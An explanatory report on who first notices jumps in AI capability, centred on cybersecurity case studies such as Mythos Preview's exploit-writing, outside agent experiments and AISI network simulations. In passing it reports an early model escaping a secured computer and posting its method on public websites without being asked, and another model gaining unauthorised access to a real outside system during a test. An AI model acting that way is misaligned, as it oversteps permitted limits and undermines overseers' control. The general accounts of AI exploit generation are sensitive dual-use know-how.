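# Who Notices AI Capability Jumps First: Developers, Outside Testers, Users or Governments

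## What a capability jump is and what counts as noticing one

A capability jump occurs when an AI model turns out to be much better at some task than earlier models or forecasts had led people to expect. The company that built the model, outside testers, users or governments could each find one. The order in which they find out matters because people can use a new ability for good or harm as soon as they have access to it, but nobody can respond, for example by repairing software or delaying a release, until somebody understands what the model can do.

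Most of the well-documented cases concern large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build these models in two main steps. In pre-training, a training procedure runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that store what it has learned) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. No one writes the model's abilities in by hand at either step, so someone has to discover afterwards what they are.

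### Three kinds of jump

The plainest kind of jump comes with a new model that is better than earlier ones. For example, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google then built PaLM without the design change they had proposed, and at 540 billion parameters it clearly beat chance, so the people who knew GPT-3 best had misjudged what it would take to overcome the failure.

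A jump can also happen without any change to the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which often makes the answer much better. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper on this method appeared 19 months after the paper on GPT-3. Judging by published research, a released model was much more capable than people thought for all that time. Wei and colleagues found that the method beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who tried it on a small model would have had good reason to abandon it. The prompts, tools, spending and further training that draw out what a model can do are together called elicitation.

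Sometimes people already know about an ability and discover a new use for it. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* records an example from Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded its rival Anthropic. While training GPT-3, OpenAI's staff found that it could write Python code, which they had not anticipated. They learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that it could also make websites in JavaScript. Website-building could be called a separate ability, and the line between an ability and a use will often be blurry. The distinction still matters because a developer has a head start in noticing what a better model can do, whereas anyone with access can stumble on a better prompt or a new use.

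### Why developers cannot read a model's abilities off its training

Developers can predict a model's loss quite well before they build it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, averaged over a very wide range of material. It falls along a smooth curve as the developer adds computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions. These curves, called scaling laws, hold over many orders of magnitude. A company can therefore pay for a large training run with some confidence that it will produce a generally better model.

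The curve doesn't show which particular things the model will be able to do, which is the central argument of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). Any single task is a tiny part of everything a model can produce, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average moves smoothly, much as a day's weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average. In the paper's clearest example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion did so 8% of the time and the version with 175 billion 80% of the time. Somebody who had seen only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the largest one to do so well.

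Ganguli and colleagues give a second reason, which matters more as models get larger. A language model accepts any text as input, and nobody can try every input, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to ask. For example, the video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 further trained for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities. Ganguli and colleagues argue that even after training ends, a model's creators may be unaware of most of what it can do. Jack Clark, one of the co-authors, later said that when GPT-4 was released, neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of its abilities (reproduced in Willison, 2023).

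Capabilities are still hard to forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that two models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on actual tasks. Post-training makes forecasting harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can shift results a long way while pre-training compute, the usual basis for a forecast, stays the same. Bengio and colleagues still list the difficulty of predicting capabilities among the basic gaps in the science.

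Researchers disagree about whether abilities really arrive suddenly. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities on which models scored near chance up to some size and well above it beyond that. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness mostly comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect answer is *p*⁵, so as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong digits, 5(1 − *p*), falls linearly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

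The reply explains a good deal but probably not everything. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews later experiments in which some jumps still appear under partial-credit scoring. It also describes luck as a third explanation. Near the critical size, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into a group that acquires the skill and a group that does not.

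The question of who notices first does not depend much on this dispute. A capability jump is a gap between what a model can do and what people expected, and even perfectly smooth progress will produce one if people measure it rarely or use the wrong measure. All-or-nothing scores are also often the ones that matter in practice, since attack code either works or does not. The sceptics' case does suggest that progress does not normally come in jumps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task and found broad, steady gains with little sign of sudden ones. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in late 2025. That is fast, but anyone who kept measuring would have seen it coming. However, averages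 over ordinary office work can hide a leap in a narrow skill, and the skills that tend to cause alarm, such as finding flaws in software, are narrow.

### The four groups

The developer is the organisation that trained the model, including its testing teams and any staff who use the model in their daily work. An outside tester is anyone outside the developer who sets out to measure what a model can do, whether a public institute, a testing firm, an academic or a researcher working alone. A user is someone who finds a capability while using the model for another purpose or playing with it. Government means intelligence agencies, cyber-defence agencies and policymaking bodies.

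Which group a borderline case belongs to depends more on purpose than on employer. The UK AI Security Institute is a state body, and in a foreword to the review by Bengio and colleagues, the British minister for AI says the government is committed to strengthening it. But it counts as an outside tester because it does the same kind of work as private testing organisations and depends on the same kind of access. An independent security researcher who probes a model on purpose is also an outside tester, even if she pays for an ordinary subscription like any user. Outside testers are not always disinterested. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent several weeks testing OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. The blogger miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that Microsoft is also OpenAI's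 largest investor.

### Five dates

A person has noticed a capability jump only once they recognise that the capability is new and that it matters. Someone who sees a model do something remarkable may take it for luck, or assume that every recent model can do it. Any case therefore has at least five dates: when the model first exists, when someone sees the capability, when someone recognises it as a jump, when someone who can act is told, and when the public learns. Who was first depends on which date is meant.

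| Date | Event | What the date marks | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A developer finishes training a model, and its staff begin to use it. | The model exists | – |
| 12 March | An engineer at the developer asks the model to tidy up a program. It finds a security flaw and writes a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to do something the program should forbid. She repairs the flaw and moves on. | Someone sees the capability | Developer |
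| 20 April | A testing firm with early access sets the model a hundred such tasks. It succeeds at 60, where the previous model managed 2. | Someone recognises a jump | Outside tester |
| 2 May | The firm informs a national cyber-defence agency, which starts to warn software makers. | Someone who can act is told | Government |
| 3 June | The model is now on sale. A customer posts a video of it breaking into his own old router, and newspapers pick it up. | The public learns | User |

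All four groups could truthfully claim to have been first. The developer had the evidence 39 days before anyone understood it. The testing firm was the first to understand it. The agency was the first body able to warn software makers generally, and most people would credit the customer, since they first heard of the jump from his video. The intervals between the dates, or lags, are more informative than the order. The public learned of the capability 94 days after the model first existed, and the longest lag was between the engineer seeing the exploit and the firm recognising what it meant. If the engineer had told her colleagues that this was something new, the developer could have held back the release at any point during that lag.

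### Stages of access

People can notice a capability only in a model they have access to, and developers usually widen access in stages. During training, only the developer has access. Its staff typically alternate between post-training and testing, so they see early versions that nobody else will.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model for their work. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, this stage lasts weeks or months, and it lasted six weeks or more for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Outsiders need an invitation to use the model at this stage. In a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent testing organisation, access to their most capable internal models and private information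 about how they used them. Governments have less access, because rules in California, New York and the European Union call for reports on the risks of internal use, and officials can learn about a model from these reports but can't use them to try it.

A developer may then give selected partners pre-release access, including outside testers and companies that want to build on the model. In 2026 the US government began to shape this stage. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, to leave time for capability assessments, and opened it to the public on July 9. Testing time varies a good deal. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release, while SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5, by miclchen's count. Some testers told the news site Axios,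 for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days instead of weeks, often through a single connection with a usage cap that they share with other testers.

Once the model becomes a public service, anyone with an account can look for new abilities, and far more people do. The developer still keeps the parameters on its own machines and can restrict or withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. Amodei said in the remark about GPT-3 that some abilities come to light only after a million people have had access to the model.

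The last stage, which many models never reach, is the release of open weights. The developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. Testers no longer need permission or face a deadline, and the developer cannot take the model back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. The estimate is based on an index of general capability, so the lag for a particular skill may be shorter or longer. But it shows roughly how long people have to notice a new capability in a closed model and prepare before a comparable one is permanently available to everyone.

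## The case that developers notice first

Developers have a new model to themselves for weeks or months, which is the obvious reason to expect them to notice a capability jump first. They also know what their earlier models could do, often on the same tests, so they can tell whether a surprising result is new. And they can test without the filters and spending limits that restrict everyone else.

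The best evidence for this position comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company tested several versions saved during training, including one without any safeguards. An outsider who asks a public model for attack code may get a refusal, which doesn't show whether the model could have written it. Outsiders also run out of tokens, the small chunks of text in which developers measure a model's work. Some outside testers tried an early Mythos Preview on simulated attacks, and its performance was still rising when they reached their token limit.

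Budgets matter because some abilities show up only rarely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran its model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a little under $20,000. One run, costing less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw, a tester who can afford 50 runs has about a 5% chance of finding it.

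### Mythos Preview, from training to announcement

Anthropic suspected during training that Mythos Preview would be unusual, though the early signs pointed to strong general abilities, not to hacking in particular. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as a version looked ready, but Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen quick checks. They looked mainly for misalignment, a tendency to act against the developer's wishes. For example, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own parameters, and it refused. The group found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead.

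Staff began to use the model widely on 24 February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to find out what hackers could do with its models, tried it that month and was staggered by the results, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Tangermann reports in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI* that Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's 15-person Frontier Red Team, told Bloomberg the team knew "within hours" that the model was different. If these recollections are right, staff noticed the jump within days of starting to use the model. Some also credited it with major contributions to AI research, but these looked smaller once colleagues checked.

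The public knew nothing of this for a month. In March Anthropic wrote, correctly, that Opus 4.6, its best model on sale, was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. But Anthropic's staff already had another model for which this wasn't true.

The news came out by accident on 26 March, 30 days after internal use began. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post describing the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had each found the material. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

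The leaked draft shows that Anthropic had recognised the jump by 26 March at the latest. It is useful evidence about timing because it doesn't depend on anyone's later recollection. Carlini's and Graham's accounts appeared only after the announcement, when the company had its own account to promote.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. It decided against a general release and gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Some outsiders knew about the model before the announcement. Early-access customers had it by the time of the leak, and Anthropic had warned US officials early, according to Fortune (2026).

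More than 99% of the flaws the team had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, so Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of them. They published digital fingerprints of some of the unpublished reports. These fingerprints reveal nothing about the reports, but once a report is public, anyone can use its fingerprint to check that exactly the same text existed when the team published the fingerprint.

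### How big the jump was

One of Anthropic's two main tests used flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them in version 148. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the unfixed version 147 and 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered, and asked it to write an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Anthropic ran five trials for each group, or 250 in all. Because the model was given the flaws, the test measures its skill at turning a flaw into an attack, not at finding one.

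The other test, which Anthropic regularly runs on its models, covers about 1,000 open-source projects. The model gets one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. The team grades the worst crash the model can cause on five levels, from an ordinary crash to a complete takeover of the program.

The table shows the results alongside those from CyberGym, a public benchmark in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a general description.

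| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Crashes at the two mildest levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers | 0 | 10 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, apparently in 250 attempts |

The size of the jump depends heavily on the row. The first two rows show the sort of progress people expect from a new model, while the last two go from almost nothing to a level that would worry anyone who runs a computer network. An exploit works only if every step works, so a moderate gain in reliability at each step can produce a very large gain in finished exploits, as with the five-digit answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Anthropic was well placed to see the jump because it had run Opus 4.6 on the same tasks weeks earlier. Someone with only the CyberGym scores could reasonably have thought nothing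 unusual had happened.

The 181 Firefox exploits are mostly repeats, because almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. That difference is large, but smaller than the ninetyfold difference in exploit counts. Anthropic also ran the test without the browser's sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer.

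Anthropic also checked the model's severity ratings by hiring security contractors to review its reports by hand. In 89% of 198 cases the contractors gave a flaw exactly the same rating as the model had, and in 98% the two ratings were within one level. Carlini and colleagues extrapolate from this to more than a thousand further critical flaws. Their estimate assumes that the 198 reports resemble the rest, which may not be true because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the reviewers first.

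Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, nobody at the company could have predicted the jump from the training plan. Staff had to discover it by using the model, as an outsider would, but they could start six weeks before most outsiders. Even some Anthropic engineers with no security training had a complete, working exploit by morning after asking the model to find a serious flaw overnight.

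### Later discoveries by developers

Anthropic kept finding new abilities in Mythos Preview for months. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found mathematical weaknesses in two encryption-related algorithms. Neither result affected any system in use. Anthropic published the findings on 28 July, 154 days after staff began using the model.

One of the algorithms was HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK is a candidate for a US government standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key length. For a small version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger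 versions remain impractical to break. The person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The other was AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study shortened versions to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still impractical because attackers would need the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choosing.

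The AES work shows how easily a developer could have missed the ability. At first the model would not work on the problem and reported that there was nothing to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that it could not do this kind of work. The Anthropic researcher told it to look for new ideas, and repeated the message whenever it turned to easier targets. It found the central idea after three more days and finished the attack a few days later. By then it had written about a billion tokens.

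Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct. They were not cryptographers, and they could not test the attack by running it, because it requires 2¹⁰⁵ messages. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the team could run it and see whether it recovered the key. The developer therefore had the AES output for weeks before human checking established that it showed a new capability. Early access helps a developer less when its own staff cannot judge what the model has produced.

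OpenAI has also reported a jump in its own models. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests for dangerous abilities, has a "high" and a "critical" level. In February 2026 the company classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high capability in cybersecurity, as Nolan notes. In September it found that Astra had reached the critical level. The framework calls for safeguards at that level even during development, when the developer may be the only one able to test the model. OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its models have crossed them.

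### The suspicion of marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks this explains much of the alarm. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he describes a "scare, hype, release" routine that goes back to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous. Several people involved, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement, and that within about two months the company was selling a version with guardrails. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with the cynics for similar reasons, but calls Fable, the version on public sale, very impressive.

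The financial motive is real, but the later release is weaker evidence of bad faith than Marcus suggests, because Carlini and colleagues had said in April that Anthropic eventually aimed to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. Even if two months was too short to develop those safeguards, the original warning could still have been sincere.

Critics also dispute the results. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objects that the Firefox test left out the sandbox, that open-weight models can do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that the model is only incrementally better than its predecessors. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport points out that language models have been finding software flaws for years and treats the rise on CyberGym as solid but ordinary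 progress. The security researcher Bruce Schneier goes further in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, saying that many smaller models are just as capable.

Schneier's claim matters most for the question of who noticed first. If smaller public models could already do all this, anyone could have found the ability earlier, and Anthropic was merely the first to publicize it. The critics have a good case on finding flaws, since Carlini and colleagues themselves say that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The case is much weaker for writing exploits, where Opus 4.6 almost always failed at a task that Mythos Preview usually completed. Newport's comparison does not address that difference, because CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw. Carlini and colleagues disclosed the sandbox's absence in a footnote, and they report a separate case in which the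 model's exploit did escape a browser's sandboxes.

Much of the outside evidence comes from people who had to fix the flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after trying an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 in Firefox 148 after its work with Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes these figures and calls the number extraordinary. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but a browser maker gains little by inventing flaws in its own product. The comparison reflects more effort as well as a better model, since Mozilla's team had been working around the clock since February. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that, according to Mozilla, an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs, so the gain was in speed and volume.

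Security firms have since checked a larger sample of the model's findings in open-source software. According to Techzine, they reviewed 1,752 of its 23,019 findings and confirmed 90.6% of those as genuine. One genuine flaw, in the widely used encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors. Anthropic says the flaw has been fixed. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model separately and also judged it a step up from earlier models.

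This evidence rebuts the charge that Anthropic made the capability up. It doesn't confirm every prediction the company made about it, and most of the flaws have not been made public because they are still unfixed. Anthropic recognised the jump within days, but software maintainers have been slower to fix the flaws. On 22 May Anthropic's public tally, copied by the security site Openwall (2026), stood at 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, with 97 known fixes. By 2 November, more than eight months after its staff got the model, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws found with its various Claude models and knew of 629 fixes, or about 12%.

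### What developers saw late

Anthropic was the first to recognise the jump in exploit-writing ability that came with Mythos Preview, though developers may not have seen every sign of it first.

Some of the earlier signs also came from developers. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its own security and AI researchers, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google had reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google's report came more than 16 months before Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview. This supports Newport's point that AI had been finding flaws for some time, but it is also an earlier case of developers noticing first.

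Other signs came from outside. The independent researcher Sean Heelan had already got earlier public models to write working exploits. Nolan recounts that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a campaign to break into roughly 30 organisations before the company detected it. The attackers knew what the tool could do for them before Anthropic did.

Anthropic was also slow to understand some of what its own model could do. The 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour of the early Mythos Preview, which emerged only during later internal use. In one test, a researcher had an early version try to break out of a secured computer and send a message. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it gave them to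 staff, and that late in its evaluations it found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

An older case took much longer to surface, about seven months. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company later searched about 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents and found three, but the search missed a group of transcripts that included this incident. Anthropic found that group only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

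## The case that outside testers notice first

Anthropic found its missing transcripts only because it was preparing material for METR, and people who expect outsiders to notice first would call that typical. A developer's staff tend to test for abilities they already have in mind, and their employer wants to release the product. Outside testers have no product to defend, and they include people who have spent their careers breaking into software or studying viruses, so they ask different questions. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it says it invites outsiders partly to guard against blind spots and self-confirmation.

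Developers know their own models best, but outside testers who give every company's models the same tasks are better placed to notice when one departs from the general trend.

Some outside testers buy access to a model after its release, like any other customer. They can try whatever they like for as long as they can afford it, but by then everyone else has the model too. Developers invite other testers to try a model before its release, but with less time and on the developer's terms.

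### Testing released models

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it concluded in the system card that the model did not improve on existing tools for exploiting software flaws. The company had hired outside security experts, who found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough, but was poor at writing exploits for them. OpenAI attributed these weaknesses to the model's tendency to make things up and the limited amount of text it could take in at once.

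Thirteen months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported a very different result. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that many organisations have not yet fixed. The team collected 15 of them, 14 from a public catalogue of software flaws and one from an academic paper. Thieves had used a form of the flaw from the academic paper to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange.

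The team then built an agent, a program that lets a model choose an action, see the result and choose again. The agent could browse websites, search the web, type commands, create files and run code. The program was 91 lines long, and the team instructed the model to be creative and not to give up.

For each flaw, the agent got the catalogue's description and five attempts on an isolated copy of the software. With GPT-4, it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once. GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none. When the team withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%), although it identified the right flaw in a third of cases. An attempt cost $3.52 on average and 40% of attempts worked, so a working exploit cost about $8.80. The team estimated that a human expert's time would cost $25 per exploit.

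The comparisons with other models and with scanners are of limited value. None of the other models was a close rival of GPT-4. The scanners search for flaws but cannot exploit them unaided, and the team could not run them on some of the software. The agent could also search the web, so it may have found instructions for attacking some of the flaws. But GPT-4 had not simply memorised the answers in training, since it exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff.

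This ability went unnoticed for at most about five months in the version of GPT-4 that Fang and colleagues tested. They give that version's knowledge cut-off as 6 November 2023, so OpenAI cannot have released it before then. OpenAI's discouraging verdict stood for 13 months, but that overstates the lag because they did not test the original GPT-4. Their experiments must have ended only weeks before publication, since one of the flaws became public on 18 March 2024.

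The newer version could also take in much more text than the original, which removed one of the weaknesses OpenAI had named. Some of the improvement therefore came from OpenAI's own work on the model, and some from giving it tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI's staff may have known privately what the combination could do, but outsiders publicly overturned the company's assessment. Earlier outside testers had supplied the evidence for that assessment, so independence alone had not kept them from underestimating the model.

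In January 2026, Sean Heelan set AI agents a harder problem. His *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes how he built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's makers) in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Nobody had published an exploit for the flaw, so the agents had to work one out by reading the source code and experimenting. The flaw itself was originally found by another of Heelan's agents, also running on Opus 4.5.

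Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as opening a command line or connecting to an attacker's machine. He gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Together, the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a specified piece of text to a specified file. Heelan had removed QuickJS's file-handling code, and other defences stopped the model from starting a second program or redirecting the first one in the usual way. GPT-5.2 got around this by chaining seven function calls through the code that runs when a program shuts down. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, though Heelan was running four agents at once and puts the true cost nearer $150.

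A researcher working alone could be confident in these results because a computer can check whether an exploit worked. QuickJS cannot normally make network connections, so if a connection arrives from it, the exploit has worked. Anthropic's staff needed almost a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was valid, but Heelan's test program could confirm an exploit at once. Outsiders with small budgets and no colleagues have a much better chance of recognising a jump in a skill when a computer can check the results.

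Heelan cautions that the results may not extend to the JavaScript programs inside Chrome and Firefox, which have at least ten times as much code as QuickJS and are at least ten times as complex. The agents got past the defences by using gaps that human attackers already know about, although they combined them in a new way. The solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, but he suspects that professionals know the trick and have never written it down.

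He argues that puzzles, artificial systems and old flaws reveal little about whether a model can break into a well-defended target. He therefore urged developers and public institutes to test their agents next on software that is hard to attack, such as Firefox or the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), and to publish how many tokens the agents used and how many exploits they produced. Even a result of zero exploits would be useful if the agents had used many tokens. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview on real software, which it published that April, came close to what he had asked for.

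Heelan published his results in mid-January. That was just under eight weeks after Opus 4.5 was released, on 24 November 2025 according to miclchen, and between five and six weeks after GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. OpenAI did not class any model as having high capability in cybersecurity until February. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had overlooked what GPT-5.2 could do, since its threshold measures something different from Heelan's scenarios. Heelan mentions that Aardvark, an OpenAI project for finding flaws, had already shown that using more tokens leads to more and better discoveries. But he was asking for a kind of public report that he had evidently not seen from either company.

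### Testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It published its first results for Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

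These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to chain many steps across several machines. AISI therefore also uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company's network that ends with the attacker in full control. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. As with Anthropic's tests, the jump looks moderate when partial progress is counted and dramatic when only finished attacks are.

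The simulated company was an easy target because it had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real network. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates computers that control industrial machinery. That failure is hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the office part of the network.

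AISI then received a newer version of the same model. It reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence on its own. If the two versions were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that a notable jump can come from a later version of an existing model, so a test result can go out of date before the public has heard of the model.

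AISI's report does not give the date testing began, so it doesn't establish whether AISI was ahead of Anthropic. AISI later described the first round as pre-deployment testing, however, and the system card Anthropic published with its 7 April announcement describes similar work by unnamed outside testers. In both accounts, the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, failed on an industrial one, and was still improving when it reached the token limit. The accounts differ on the human expert's time, which Anthropic puts at over 10 hours and AISI at 20. The unnamed tester was probably AISI, and if so, AISI had results before 7 April.

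Anthropic's staff began using the model widely on 24 February, so AISI's first tests probably fell within the following six weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* puts AISI's access in April, which would leave less than a week before the announcement. If that is right, AISI was confirming something Anthropic already knew, because Anthropic had recognised the jump by 26 March at the latest.

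The outside testing did add something, because none of Anthropic's own published tests involved a whole network. Those tests covered hacking puzzles, reproducing known flaws and exploiting Firefox. A model that can exploit a single program might still fail to work through dozens of machines, so the outside tests established a further ability. Anthropic may have run network tests that it did not publish, but the network evidence in its system card came from outsiders. The outsiders also ran a harder test, in which the model could not find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

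Outsiders can also bring problems that a model has never seen. One group gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning research task whose solution nobody had published. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with and test the same ideas. They considered the model a significant step up but found that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

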